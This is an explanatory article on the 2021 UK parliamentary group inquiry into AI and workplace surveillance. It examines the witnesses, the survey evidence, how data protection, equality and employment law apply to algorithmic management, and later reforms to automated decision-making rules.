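# The 2021 UK parliamentary group inquiry into AI and surveillance in the workplace

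## Who ran the inquiry, what it asked and who gave evidence

In 2021 the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on the Future of Work, a cross-party group of British MPs and peers, held an inquiry called "AI and Surveillance in the Workplace". It examined how employers use software to watch, direct and judge their workers. Ten witnesses spoke in three sessions between May and July. In its report, *The New Frontier* (2021), published that November, the group concluded that constant monitoring and automated targets were harming workers and that British law had fallen behind the technology. It asked the government for a new act to bring the law up to date.

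The group examined "algorithmic systems" and not only AI, because it considered AI often hard to separate from other software that makes significant decisions. An algorithmic system is any software that makes or shapes decisions about work, whether it acts alone or gives a score to a manager who then decides. A program that fills a shift rota by a fixed formula counts, even if it does not learn from data. Algorithmic management is the use of such systems to allocate, direct, monitor or assess work, or to discipline workers. One example is a warehouse scanner that times each item a worker picks and flags anyone who falls below a target rate.

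### What kind of body it was

MPs and peers form APPGs around a shared interest, such as a country, a disease or an industry. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), which still applied in 2021, required each group to admit any member of either House and to have at least one officer from the governing party and one from the main opposition. In return, a group could call itself "parliamentary" and book rooms at Westminster. It was not an official body, and the *Guide* warned groups against presenting themselves in a way that might get them confused with select committees.

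Select committees, the formal bodies through which Parliament scrutinises the government, have powers that an APPG lacks. *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers*, a King's College London guide for academics, explains that a select committee can summon witnesses and request documents, and that the government has to respond to its reports. An APPG can only invite people, and ministers are free to ignore what it publishes. Employers therefore did not have to explain their software to Davis, Lewis and their colleagues, and ministers did not have to respond to the inquiry's report.

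The rules also prescribe a notice for every APPG report, stating that neither House nor any committee has approved it and that the views are the group's own. The notice should appear on the front cover or its online equivalent. In *The New Frontier* it is on page 31, which may partly explain why some coverage misdescribed the group. Personnel Today's *Algorithms assault workers dignity hear MPs as they call for legislation* described a witness as giving evidence "to the committee". In *AI in the workplace*, Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon attributed the report to "The UK Government's" APPG and expected it to gain some traction within government because of who chaired the group. None of the chairs held government office. *Artificial Intelligence at Work and “people first” AI Regulation*, by the law firm CMS, correctly told clients that APPGs have no official status, and distinguished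 this one from the separate APPG on Artificial Intelligence.

### Chairs, secretariat and money

The group first registered in March 2017, according to Parallel Parliament's *Future of Work APPG*, an unofficial copy of its entry in the parliamentary register. MPs and peers re-formed it six months before the inquiry began. IFOW (2020) gave the new registration date as 2 November 2020 and the chairs as David Davis, a Conservative MP, and Clive Lewis, a Labour MP. The vice-chairs came from the Conservatives, Labour, the Scottish National Party and the Liberal Democrats. One of them, the Labour peer Jim Knight, signed the report's introduction as a third chair in November 2021.

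The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a think tank founded by the economist Christopher Pissarides, the technologist Naomi Climer and the employment barrister Anna Thomas, was the group's secretariat and research partner. The group's register entry from January 2021, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament, lists the secretariat as a benefit in kind and records no direct financial benefits. It also lists Abigail Gilbert of IFOW as the group's public contact. Four months later, she was one of the inquiry's witnesses. IFOW also supported the research and writing of the report. The APPG on the Future of Work thanks one outside funder, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, for supporting the inquiry, but does not give a sum.

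None of this was irregular. Many APPGs rely on charities or think tanks for staff, since MPs rarely have time to run a research programme. In *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), the House of Commons Committee on Standards proposed tighter rules out of concern that companies or hostile states might buy access to politicians. It found little support in either House for barring outside secretariats, and proposed barring them only where a foreign government provided or paid for them. The risk with a body like IFOW is milder and harder to regulate. King's College London notes that a group's objectives are likely to align with those of the organisation behind it. Politicians seem to think the connection worth declaring. At a House of Commons committee hearing, the MP Justin Madders stated for the record that IFOW clerks the group.

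### Why 2021, and by what yardstick

Before the pandemic, most public worry about technology and work was about machines replacing people. When millions of employees began working from home, attention shifted to the software managers could use to monitor them. The APPG on the Future of Work reported that the use of monitoring and management software had risen significantly during the pandemic. It based this on the testimony of three of its witnesses and cited no count of employers using it.

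The second reason the group gave for its inquiry was *The Amazonian Era*, a study by Gilbert and Thomas that the group's own secretariat, IFOW, had published shortly before the first session. Thomas (2021) reported in *IFOW Newsletter May 2021* that the study found the tools of the gig economy were spreading into established firms. As the hearings opened, Davis and Lewis publicly relied on this research from one side, citing its key findings in a *Times* article about the launch of the inquiry.

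The group judged the evidence against the Good Work Charter, which also came from IFOW. The charter lists ten principles: access to work, fair pay, fair conditions, equality, dignity, autonomy, wellbeing, support, participation and learning. Some of these, especially equality, have firm legal content in Britain, while others, such as autonomy, are aspirations that no employer is bound to meet. The group endorsed all ten, concluded that the harms it had found affected every one of them, and proposed the charter as a checklist for anyone assessing a new system. A reader who cares mainly about output or cost could accept every fact in the report but weigh them differently.

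### The three sessions

The first session, on 18 May, covered how AI and surveillance technologies were changing the experience and quality of work "from the perspective of the people doing it", in the words of IFOW's *APPG for the Future of Work launch inquiry* (2021). The second, on 8 June, covered how existing law applied. The third, on 13 July, seems to have covered what should be done, judging by the proposals the group drew from it. The second and third sessions each had three or four witnesses and were scheduled for 90 minutes, including the politicians' questions.

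| Session | Witness | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Abigail Gilbert | Head of research at IFOW |
| 18 May | Mary Towers | Employment rights officer at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and leader of its AI project |
| 18 May | James Bloodworth | Journalist, author of *Hired: Six Months Undercover in Low-Wage Britain* |
| 8 June | Helen Mountfield QC | Barrister in constitutional, human rights and equality law |
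| 8 June | Jeremias Adams-Prassl | Professor of law at Oxford, specialist in employment law |
| 8 June | Emma Wright | Director of the Institute of AI, a cross-party non-profit that works with legislators |
| 13 July | David Leslie | Ethics theme lead at the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI |
| 13 July | Tabitha Goldstaub | Chair of the AI Council, which advised the government; board member of techUK, the technology industry's trade body |
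| 13 July | Andrew Pakes | Research director and a deputy general secretary of the union Prospect |
| 13 July | Anne-Marie Imafidon | Co-founder of Stemettes, a social enterprise that encourages girls into science and technology |

Imafidon's place in the table is an inference. The APPG on the Future of Work gives no date for her evidence, but IFOW named the full panels for the first two sessions and she was on neither. Three of the report's endnotes wrongly date the legal session to 18 May, though an earlier one correctly gives 8 June. Thomas's May newsletter announced the session for that date, and Thomas (2021), in *IFOW Newsletter June 2021*, confirmed that Mountfield, Adams-Prassl and Wright had spoken that month.

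### The range of views

The session was about workers' experience of their jobs, but its first panel consisted of a researcher, a union official and a journalist. Bloodworth could describe productivity targets from experience because he had worked undercover in low-wage jobs for a book published in 2018. Gilbert and Towers could report what their organisations had learned from surveys and interviews. None of the ten witnesses appeared as a current warehouse picker, driver or call-centre worker, or as an office employee with monitoring software on their laptop.

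No one appeared as an employer either. The group's conclusion mentions evidence from business, and the closest witness to that is Goldstaub, who had co-founded CogX, a technology festival, and sat on techUK's board. But she appeared as chair of a government advisory council, and in her quoted remarks she favoured early intervention by companies. No serving regulator spoke. Leslie came closest, having written guidance on explaining AI decisions that the Turing Institute issued jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

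A warehouse operator could have told the MPs how it set its targets, how often a manager overrode the software and whether anyone had studied the effect on injuries. A software supplier could have put the objection that full explanations would expose trade secrets and let workers game the system. The APPG on the Future of Work considered that objection, but cited a law journal article for it. There is no record of whether the group invited any employer and was refused.

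Some groups that did not give evidence might have agreed with what the inquiry heard. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, sent its own survey findings to a parliamentary committee, and CIPD's *Written Evidence* reports that 73% of employees felt monitoring technology would damage trust between workers and employers. Human resources managers might have supported much of what the unions said but disputed the remedy.

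The links to IFOW are a more serious limit than the absence of business. Gilbert worked there and Imafidon was a trustee. Mountfield had chaired its Equality Task Force, whose report, *Mind the Gap*, had already proposed the inquiry's main recommendation, an Accountability for Algorithms Act. In the central passage on the law, the group accepts Mountfield's evidence that regulation is inadequate and cites *Mind the Gap* as the detailed analysis in support, so the evidence and its corroboration come, in effect, from one source. Gilbert's testimony about key workers likewise rested on *The Amazonian Era*, which she had co-written. Of the 55 endnotes in the inquiry's report, 21 draw on IFOW's own publications, surveys or classifications. IFOW disclosed at least part of this in its launch notice, *MPs call on the government to urgently regulate use of AI* (2021), which says that the report cites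 both studies.

Part of the explanation is that few people in Britain worked on the subject. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights at Work*, questioned three witnesses on AI and surveillance in the workplace, and two of them were Adams-Prassl and Thomas. It was a formal committee of both Houses with no think tank as its secretariat, yet it called on much the same people. Their ties have since become closer, as Pakes is now an MP and, according to IFOW's *APPG on the Future of Work*, co-chairs the parliamentary group with Lord Knight, while IFOW remains its secretariat.

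The narrow panel matters more for claims about what happens inside workplaces, how common it is and how much harm it does than for arguments about what the Equality Act requires. Anyone can check the legal arguments against the Act itself, but the claims about workplaces depend far more on who collected the information and whom they asked. The first session needs the closest scrutiny because those claims carry most weight there.

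### Written evidence and records

The group also asked the public for evidence. Thomas's May newsletter gives an email address for people who wanted to know more about the call. Searches for the text of the call, any submissions and a transcript of the sessions found nothing, and it is unclear whether a recording exists. The APPG on the Future of Work lists no written submissions, and the endnotes to its report refer to oral testimony and published research. The group writes that the evidence it received suggests that non-unionised workplaces commonly introduce technology with no consultation at all, but the endnote to that sentence cites only Bloodworth's appearance on 18 May.

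The group should have kept minutes of these sessions. Under the rules of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards, any meeting with an outside speaker was a formal one, and a group had to publish its minutes or supply them on request for at least five years. That period ended between May and July 2026 for these sessions, and the rules required minutes to record only attendance and decisions in any case. What the ten witnesses said now survives mainly in the quotations and paraphrases that the group chose to print, so an outsider cannot tell whether a witness qualified a claim under questioning or whether any of the politicians argued the employers' case.

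## First session: how monitoring and automated targets affect workers

Of the three people who spoke on 18 May, only Bloodworth had done the kind of work under discussion. He told the group that managers gave workers productivity targets, which the managers said reflected how fast other people were working. The workers had "no oversight of the algorithm itself" and could not tell whether anyone was hitting those rates, but they knew they could lose their jobs for missing them. Bloodworth does not name the employer in the passage that the APPG on the Future of Work printed. He had done the undercover work at least three years before he spoke to the MPs.

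Fairwork (2024), a research project that rates companies on working conditions, described a very similar case more recently. Aleah, an Amazon worker, does not really know how the company calculates her "rate". She knows only that falling below an acceptable pace can lead to coaching and perhaps discipline, including a negative entry in the software managers use to track productivity, quality, safety and behaviour. A hidden calculation matters even if the target is reasonable. If the "other people" in Bloodworth's warehouse or shop handled lighter goods or worked shorter shifts, the comparison would be unfair, and the workers being compared could not find out.

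Gilbert said that women were cancelling care responsibilities to take shifts announced at the last minute, that workers had stopped talking to each other to keep up the pace, and that disabled workers were quitting or losing their jobs because they could not meet the standard. The group added that workers feel constantly "on call" when employers send automated shift instructions to their personal phones. Gilbert's printed testimony includes no figures or workplace names.

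Towers presented the TUC's research on consultation and trust. The group quoted her only on the TUC's wish for new technology to benefit workers as well as employers and technology companies. It relied on the TUC's surveys for evidence of workers' experience.

### The human data cycle

Gilbert's account of why this happens comes from *The Amazonian Era*, the study she wrote with Thomas at IFOW. They argue that firms are redefining work in narrow terms that an algorithm can measure. They describe a "human data cycle" in which a firm records what workers do, sets a standard from the records, and then intervenes to bring behaviour into line with the standard. The firm then records the changed behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

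Their example is a supermarket cashier, "Virginia". Sensors measure the queue at her till, the till logs how fast she scans, and both figures feed into her appraisal. The recording step leaves out a lot, such as whether a customer needed help with packing or wanted to talk, so a cashier who spends time with these customers looks slow. At the second step, the store turns the records into an expectation. At the third, the appraisal gives Virginia a reason to scan faster and talk less, even if nobody has told her to.

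The loop can also push the standard upwards. For example, if four cashiers scan 16, 18, 20 and 22 items a minute (invented figures), their average is 19. If the store makes 19 the standard and the two slower cashiers speed up to meet it, the average rises to 20. When 20 becomes the next standard, the same two fall short again, although both did what their manager asked. A store could prevent this by fixing the standard once, or by basing it on a pace people can keep up safely. British supermarkets would have to say whether they do this, and none of them gave evidence.

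The practices in Gilbert's testimony depend on software to different degrees. A supervisor with a stopwatch could enforce a uniform rate that a disabled worker cannot meet. Software makes the timing continuous and cheap, and may remove the supervisor who would have made an exception. Last-minute scheduling depends more on software, because software that forecasts demand lets an employer wait longer before deciding how many people to call in. But it also requires contracts that allow workers to be called in at short notice.

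### What the study can show

Gilbert and Thomas interviewed frontline workers and technology developers, held focus groups, visited a site and wrote case studies of three firms. They also reviewed 30 worker platforms and surveyed members of USDAW, the shopworkers' union. The developers reported that employers were experimenting with data from invasive monitoring "just because they can". Interviews and case studies are a good way to learn how a system works and what it is like to work under it, but three firms are too few to tell how common such systems are, particularly if the researchers picked firms where technology had changed a lot.

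The survey measured what workers knew about the use of their data, not whether that use harmed them. Between August and October 2020, IFOW and USDAW asked members whether they knew how their employer used their data, if it did, to assess or predict their performance. Of the 974 who answered, 67% were "not at all confident" that they knew. A random sample of shopworkers this size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these were union members who chose to answer. Because the question included "if it did", a shopworker whose employer collects nothing could also give the same answer as one whose scan rate decides their appraisal. The figure is still decent evidence that workers don't know how their data is used, as Bloodworth said he didn't.

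On another question, 48% of 1,459 respondents felt less valued by their employer than five years before. A summary of *The Amazonian Era* published by one of its funders, Trust for London, gives 55.7% for what seems to be the same question, without a sample size. The two percentages may be based on different groups of respondents. The summary also reports that 49% felt less fulfilled by their work after changes in the previous five years and that 38% felt less valued by society. Even 48% is a large share, but it is hard to attribute the unhappiness to software, because the question covers everything that happened to respondents in five years and they answered it some months into a pandemic that had made shop work more dangerous.

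Supermarkets were also changing how they hired. In *Sociotechnical Change in British Supermarkets*, Winton (2025) found that food retailers adopted more technology while relying more on labour, particularly on a flexible pool of workers they could hire quickly and later let go. Someone who felt disposable in 2020 might have been reacting to that staffing policy. The scheduling software may have made the policy easier to run, but researchers cannot separate the effects of the two with a survey that asks only how people feel.

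A union survey could overstate or understate the harm from workplace surveillance. People with a grievance are more likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would push the figures up. But the APPG on the Future of Work heard that the worst cases of surveillance were in workplaces that unions had been unable to enter. If so, a survey of union members misses the people who are worst off, which would make the figures too low.

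### The TUC's polling

The group relied on a TUC figure for its finding that employers rarely consult staff. Only 31% of workers agreed that their employer consulted staff before bringing in new technology. The TUC also found that only 28% were comfortable with technology making decisions about people at work, but the group did not print this figure. Both figures come from the TUC's *Technology managing people*, which combined polling by the research firm BritainThinks with the TUC's own survey of workers and union representatives and a literature review. The TUC was promising a follow-up for early 2021 at the time, which dates the report to 2020. The TUC's summary gives no sample size or fieldwork dates for the poll.

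The remaining 69% may include workers who did not know or had no view, so it is not the share of workplaces that failed to consult. The 28% measures attitudes, and people can dislike the idea of software judging them without having experienced it. The TUC's figures on experience are lower. As far as they knew, 22% of respondents had experienced such technology in managing absence, 15% in ratings, and 14% each in allocating work and in timetabling shifts, the use Gilbert described.

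The TUC thought the true figures were probably far higher, because 89% of respondents answered "yes" or "not sure" when asked whether their employer might be using these technologies without their knowledge. That inference is weak, because almost anyone can truthfully say that something might be happening without their knowledge. The answers do show that workers' reports are a poor way to count systems that run in the background.

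*Written Evidence by the Trades Union Congress*, sent to Parliament in March 2023, reports a later BritainThinks online survey of 2,209 workers in England and Wales. The survey took place in December 2021, a month after the inquiry published its report. Some 60% of respondents had experienced monitoring or surveillance, up from 53% in 2020. If the 2020 sample was about as large, the seven-point rise is more than chance alone would normally produce.

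The same poll is relevant to Gilbert's claim about disabled workers. Among people with a severe disability or condition, 39% said their employer monitored all their activities, compared with 21% of those with no disability. The figures were 33% for Black, Asian and minority ethnic workers and 19% for white workers. These figures are unadjusted, and the gaps may partly reflect differences in the jobs each group does. The gap for disabled workers makes it more plausible that they suffer more from monitoring, but the poll did not cover whether monitoring had driven them out of work.

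### What independent research had found

The APPG on the Future of Work could have checked its evidence against a review independent of IFOW and the unions, Ball's (2021) *Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace*, written for the European Commission's research centre. Ball assessed 398 articles and found that excessive monitoring increases stress and resistance, lowers job satisfaction and commitment to the employer, and makes people more inclined to leave. The APPG did not cite Ball. It cited four other works for its "growing body of evidence" of harm, two of them from American law journals, and gave no separate endnote for its sentence linking pervasive monitoring to worse mental and physical health.

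Ball's review supports the witnesses on the direction of the effect and would have given the group stronger evidence on stress, but the group would have had to make a narrower claim. Her finding is about excessive monitoring, and she concluded that the damage depends on how an employer designs the monitoring and on the management around it. The risks she lists include jobs with little autonomy, weak support from supervisors, unfair or opaque procedures, and employers using data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. Virginia's job, as Gilbert and Thomas describe it, has at least the first of these. By contrast, Ball found that before the pandemic, checking only the finished work suited remote staff better because it left them some autonomy, provided that their output was measurable and their supervisor competent.

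She also found a shortage of research on people monitored at home during the pandemic and people who work through digital platforms. This left the inquiry short of evidence on home monitoring, even though the rise in such monitoring was one of the group's reasons for holding it.

### The employers' case

The nearest thing to the missing employers' evidence came two years later, when a parliamentary committee asked the CIPD, the personnel managers' body, whether and why firms use surveillance. In *Workplace surveillance and AI*, from October 2023, the CIPD called "surveillance" a loaded term compared with "monitoring or measuring performance". It said that employers check that people do their jobs and follow company policy, and that software lets them do so consistently and at scale. A typical case is a program that flags inappropriate internet use to a manager.

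The CIPD also described benefits for workers. Regular, personalised feedback from AI can help employees develop in jobs with structured performance reviews. Managers have spotted signs of burnout in email traffic and stepped in early. At one printer company, operators wear a device at least once a year to check that they lift boxes without injuring their backs. CIPD (2022) added that some jobs require monitoring, for example where a firm bills clients by the hour, but warned that staff will be suspicious if there is no clear reason for it.

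These examples deserve the same caution as Gilbert's. A case of software catching burnout shows that it can happen, but the CIPD gave no figures for how often it does. Still, the examples show a gap in the inquiry's evidence. A device worn once a year to protect someone's back and a sensor that feeds data into an appraisal all day both monitor how people work, but the group heard only about harmful monitoring.

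The CIPD has a point about the word "surveillance", since wording does seem to affect how people answer. In an earlier CIPD survey of managers and workers, 88% thought increased workplace monitoring had more downsides than benefits. In a later poll of managers, 53% favoured monitoring online activity on employer-owned devices. The respondents differed as well as the questions, so wording cannot be the whole explanation. "Monitoring" is not neutral either, because the same mild word covers both timesheets and software that reads facial expressions. Ball mostly used both terms, writing "surveillance/monitoring".

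Managers are also divided over the technology. When the CIPD asked 2,119 bosses about eight ways of monitoring home workers, 45% did not accept any of them, and no method had more than 24% support. The CIPD's position on consultation is close to that of the unions. Its technology adviser, Hayfa Mohdzaini, said in People Management's *Third of UK firms deploy ‘bossware’ to track staff activity, survey reveals* (2025) that consulting employees before introducing new technology is essential to building trust.

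### How far monitoring has spread

The poll that produced the 53% figure is also the main recent British source on how many employers monitor staff. The Chartered Management Institute (CMI), a professional body, surveyed over 900 managers for it. According to Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025), 36% said their organisation monitored the online activity of on-site workers, 32% that of hybrid teams and 30% that of remote staff. ITPro reported that nearly a third did not know what their employer tracked, so the true share may be higher. Estimates from other years differ widely, partly because researchers asked different people different questions. The lowest estimate, which Computer Weekly reported, comes from the compliance company Skillcast.

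| Date | Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Skillcast, in Computer Weekly | Employers | Using or planning software to monitor home workers | 1 in 5 |
| December 2021 | TUC | 2,209 workers | Any experience of monitoring or surveillance | 60% |
| Cited in October 2023 | CIPD | "Bosses" | Software that monitors home workers' productivity | 4 in 10 |
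| September 2025 | CMI, in Management-Issues | Over 900 managers | Monitoring of online activity | 30% to 36% |

These figures don't show a trend, because each row measures something different. A third of managers is also not the same as a third of organisations, because large employers have more managers to poll. However, when the government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring in July 2026, it said that use had increased significantly in recent years, according to *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*, a briefing by the law firm BDBF. The government also acknowledged in the consultation that estimates vary widely, according to another law firm, DAC Beachcroft.

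The CMI's evidence on effects consists only of managers' opinions. Among the 42% who opposed online monitoring, 79% said that it undermines trust and 58% that it harms morale, or about a third and a quarter of everyone polled. Supporters gave security reasons, such as preventing misuse of systems (56%) and protecting sensitive data (55%), far more often than managing performance and workload (27%), so much of the monitoring in the poll may have little to do with productivity targets. The poll also concerns online activity, so it may miss most of what happens to a warehouse picker or a cashier like Virginia.

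Unions have continued to report harm, and from a wider range of jobs. CWU (2026), the communication workers' union, told a government consultation that monitoring was increasing stress and sickness absence among its members in postal, telecoms, technology and financial services work, at significant cost to employers. Some of the survey evidence is old. The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, its September 2026 response to the same consultation, cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of Prospect, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology.

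In 2021 the APPG on the Future of Work wrote that the adverse effects of AI were "economy-wide", citing only Gilbert's evidence. Later figures partly support this, since they show that monitoring is common in British offices as well as warehouses, and Ball's review gives good reason to expect harm where monitoring is excessive. But nobody has established how many workplaces monitor excessively or how many people are worse off as a result, so the claim of economy-wide harm remains unproven. In *The Amazonian Era*, Gilbert and Thomas had already asked the Office for National Statistics to start measuring how many firms adopt these technologies and what happens to their workers.

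## Second session: whether existing law holds anyone accountable

On 8 June 2021 Mountfield, Adams-Prassl and Wright told the MPs and peers how far British law gave workers harmed by monitoring grounds for a claim and someone to bring it against. Mountfield said that the Equality Act generally puts no duty on employers or software designers to think about discrimination in advance. Adams-Prassl said that regulation predated machine learning, and that the technology had spread from Uber and Amazon warehouses to professional firms and universities. If you don't understand what data someone is collecting about you, Wright asked, "how would you go about rectifying a decision made with it?"

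The APPG on the Future of Work concluded that the harms lie "between data protection, labour and equality laws". It also found that many regulators and inspectorates share responsibility, and that there are gaps in their mandates and resources. Its report includes almost none of the witnesses' legal reasoning. Adams-Prassl explained more of his reasoning to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2023, and the committee published an uncorrected transcript.

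A case from IFOW's research helps to test the finding. An app and a camera track the route, drops and stops of "Adam", a delivery driver. In a hypothetical version of his case, Adam has diabetes and stops more often than his colleagues to eat and check his blood sugar. The software scores him as slow, and the delivery company dismisses him because of the score.

### Data protection law

In 2021 the UK's data protection regulation covered Adam whether he was an employee or self-employed. He could demand a copy of his tracking records, footage and score from the delivery company, and ask it to correct mistakes. If it refused, he could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The app's supplier would not normally have to respond to his requests if it only handled the data on the company's instructions.

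Article 22 also protected Adam from significant decisions made solely by automated means, unless they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a contract or consent allowed such a decision, he could still give his side, contest the result and ask for a person to review it. Adams-Prassl told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that fully automated dismissal would probably be unlawful under Article 22. Sian McKinley, an employment barrister at Herbert Smith Freehills, agreed and added that consent is a doubtful basis at work because employers have so much more power than employees.

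Adam's claim under Article 22 would fail if a manager had considered the score and then decided to dismiss him. McKinley said that in the cases her firm saw, software usually gathered the evidence and a person made the decision. Article 22 also offered little help with routine automated instructions. An instruction to finish the next drop in four minutes is probably not a "significant" decision by itself, even if hundreds of them determine how hard Adam works.

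The company also had to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO says in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination* that the assessment should include measures against the risk of discrimination. So the APPG on the Future of Work overstated the problem when it wrote that companies were "not required to produce any assessment" of how these systems affect their workforce, and it encouraged employers in an endnote to disclose these assessments voluntarily. The gap in the law was that the company did not have to show Adam the assessment, and could write one about privacy and bias without considering whether the schedule left him time for lunch.

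### Equality law

The Equality Act 2010 protects people against discrimination based on characteristics such as sex, race, age and disability. *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, by the barristers Allen and Masters, concluded that algorithms could lead to claims of direct discrimination, indirect discrimination, harassment and failure to make reasonable adjustments. Adam's diabetes would probably count as a disability. If the company knew about it, his best claim would be that the company should have adjusted the target. He could also claim indirect discrimination, arguing that a uniform target puts people with his condition at a disadvantage and that the company cannot justify it.

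He would bring either claim against the company. McKinley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an employer is liable for a discriminatory decision even if it bought the software and does not know what data the developer trained it on. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove another reason for its decision. McKinley said that under European case law, a lack of transparency might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer. The cases did not involve technology, so a tribunal would have to extend them.

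An employer can defeat a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that its practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Adams-Prassl gave the example of a ride-hailing driver who has to log on by facial recognition. The software works best on white men's faces, and a driver it fails to recognise may be accused of fraud and lose the job. The company could argue that passengers' safety justifies the check. Adams-Prassl and two colleagues have therefore argued that such cases are direct discrimination, which employers generally cannot justify.

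Without a protected characteristic, Adam has no claim under the Act. If he is slow because his round has more stairs than other drivers', the company can treat him as harshly as it treats everyone else. Thomas of IFOW told the same committee that systems may also sort people by postcode or voice, neither of which is a protected characteristic, or by a combination of traits.

Mountfield's point was that Adam can sue after he loses his job, but the company did not have to check beforehand how its target would affect disabled drivers. Public bodies do have such a duty, because they must consider equality when they make decisions. The law firm Fieldfisher explains in *AI governance moving up the agenda in public services* that they should do this before deciding to use an AI system, gather evidence from staff and equality groups, and keep records. A lack of data about a protected group does not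 excuse them. A council that employed Adam would have to follow these steps, unlike a private courier firm.

### Employment law

If Adam was an employee with two years' service in 2021, he could claim unfair dismissal. The company would have to show a fair reason and a reasonable procedure, which would be difficult if nobody there could explain the score. If he was genuinely self-employed, as many couriers are, at least on paper, he could not bring this claim. Even as an employee, he had no general right outside health and safety law to challenge the pace of work while he still had the job.

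His rights to consultation were also limited. Employees in firms with at least 50 staff could ask for a formal arrangement to inform and consult them, and a recognised union could raise the app in negotiations. Without either, employment law required the company to consult the drivers only on health and safety before installing the camera, although data protection law required it to tell them about it. Adams-Prassl told the 2021 inquiry that works councils, the elected staff bodies in German firms, had been constructive when employers brought in technology.

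A tribunal hearing Adam's case would also have to respect his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Bărbulescu v Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on an employer that had read a worker's private messages. Adams-Prassl called the judgment "a fundamental shift". Telling staff about even very intrusive monitoring used to be enough, but an employer now also has to show that the monitoring is proportionate to its purpose. A camera that records the road in case of a collision would be easier to justify than one that films Adam's face all day.

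But few workers use Article 8 to stop monitoring. McKinley said people are reluctant to sue an employer they still work for. Article 8 more often comes up after a dismissal, he said, when an employee argues that the employer should not have used the evidence. Adam would probably have to lose his job before a tribunal considered whether the camera was lawful.

### Who answers for the score

The supplier of Adam's app writes the scoring rule, the delivery company chooses the target, and a depot manager acts on the result. The Institute for the Future of Work's *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), a summary of *Mind the Gap*, identifies seven critical choices in designing and using such systems, any of which can introduce bias. Thomas told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that those choices often involve several organisations. For instance, a recruitment system may combine an employer's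 own software, a bought-in tool and data from a broker.

Adams-Prassl called the problem "a lack of managerial agency". Much of employment and equality law regulates how managers use their authority, so it becomes harder to apply when software takes over their functions. He described an American case in which workers alleged that a large online retail and logistics company had targeted trade unionists for dismissal. The company argued that the warehouse manager neither understood nor controlled the productivity system that had dismissed the workers. Adams-Prassl thought this "a pretty clever defence", because it suggested that nobody had acted out of hostility to the union.

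The defence is strongest where a claim depends on a manager's motive. It would be much weaker against Adam's claim for a reasonable adjustment, because a uniform target can disadvantage him whatever the manager intended. So the law does make the employer answerable for disability discrimination, but the employer may be unable to explain or change the tool. Adams-Prassl said that small firms in particular buy their software and are "at the mercy of the vendors". Some may not have chosen algorithmic management, since suppliers increasingly build it into everyday office programs.

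Adam has no contract with the supplier. The Equality Act has provisions on helping someone else to discriminate, but McKinley mentioned them only in passing. She wanted developers to be required to disclose what data they had trained a tool on and which country they had calibrated it for, because a tool that complies with American law may still discriminate unlawfully in Britain. The legal scholar Blackham has also looked to third-party liability and supply-chain regulation to make equality law work for algorithms. In 2021 Wright asked whether AI might need something like the tests a new drug has to pass before it goes on sale.

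Responsibility for enforcing the law is also divided. The ICO could investigate how Adam's company used his data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could take up discrimination, and an employment tribunal could rule on his dismissal. IFOW concludes in its summary that no single body oversees AI at work and that existing regulators lack effective powers over big data companies. Overlapping laws help Adam somewhat, because he can use a data request to find evidence for a discrimination claim. But he has to know that he needs both and that they involve different authorities.

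### Harms that no individual can see

Even a worker who knows the law may find nothing to complain about until someone compares many workers. Suppose an app gives slightly worse rounds to 200 drivers from certain postcodes, and each loses £4 a week, or more than £40,000 a year between them. No driver can see the pattern in their own data, and hardly anyone would go to a tribunal over £4. Thomas told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that relying on an individual to complain afterwards is not enough, because these systems make predictions about groups.

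Workers can get round this to some extent by pooling their data. Computer Weekly's *New law needed to rein in AI-powered workplace surveillance* mentions a Dutch case in which the court rejected Uber and Ola's argument that drivers who acted together to obtain their data were abusing an individual right. Pooling still requires enough drivers to know one another and file requests, which is harder if, like Adam, they work alone in a van.

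### What happened to Article 22

In the same month as the hearing, a government taskforce proposed scrapping Article 22's safeguards, in particular the need for a human to review algorithmic decisions. Pakes, who spoke at the third session, objected that ministers should instead be updating workers' rights for the age of AI. Another data bill was before Parliament when Adams-Prassl testified in 2023, but it lapsed with the 2024 general election.

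The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought them into force for decisions taken from 5 February 2026. The law has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards, as the data protection lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

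Adam's company could now use software to dismiss him without first fitting the decision into one of the old exceptions. It would have to tell him about the decision, let him make representations, provide human intervention if he wanted it and allow him to contest the result. These rights are much the same as before, so the taskforce did not get everything it asked for. But Adam has lost the general prohibition, which required employers to justify automating such a decision.

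A stricter rule still applies if the decision relies even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. The company needs Adam's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. If the software uses only the length of his stops, the looser rule probably applies, even though software with no record of his diabetes is more likely to penalise him for it.

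Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can issue regulations on what qualifies. The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the draft requires someone trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks to step in before the decision takes effect, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. By that standard, the American warehouse manager would not count, and in Britain the company's defence would help to prove that the dismissal was solely automated.

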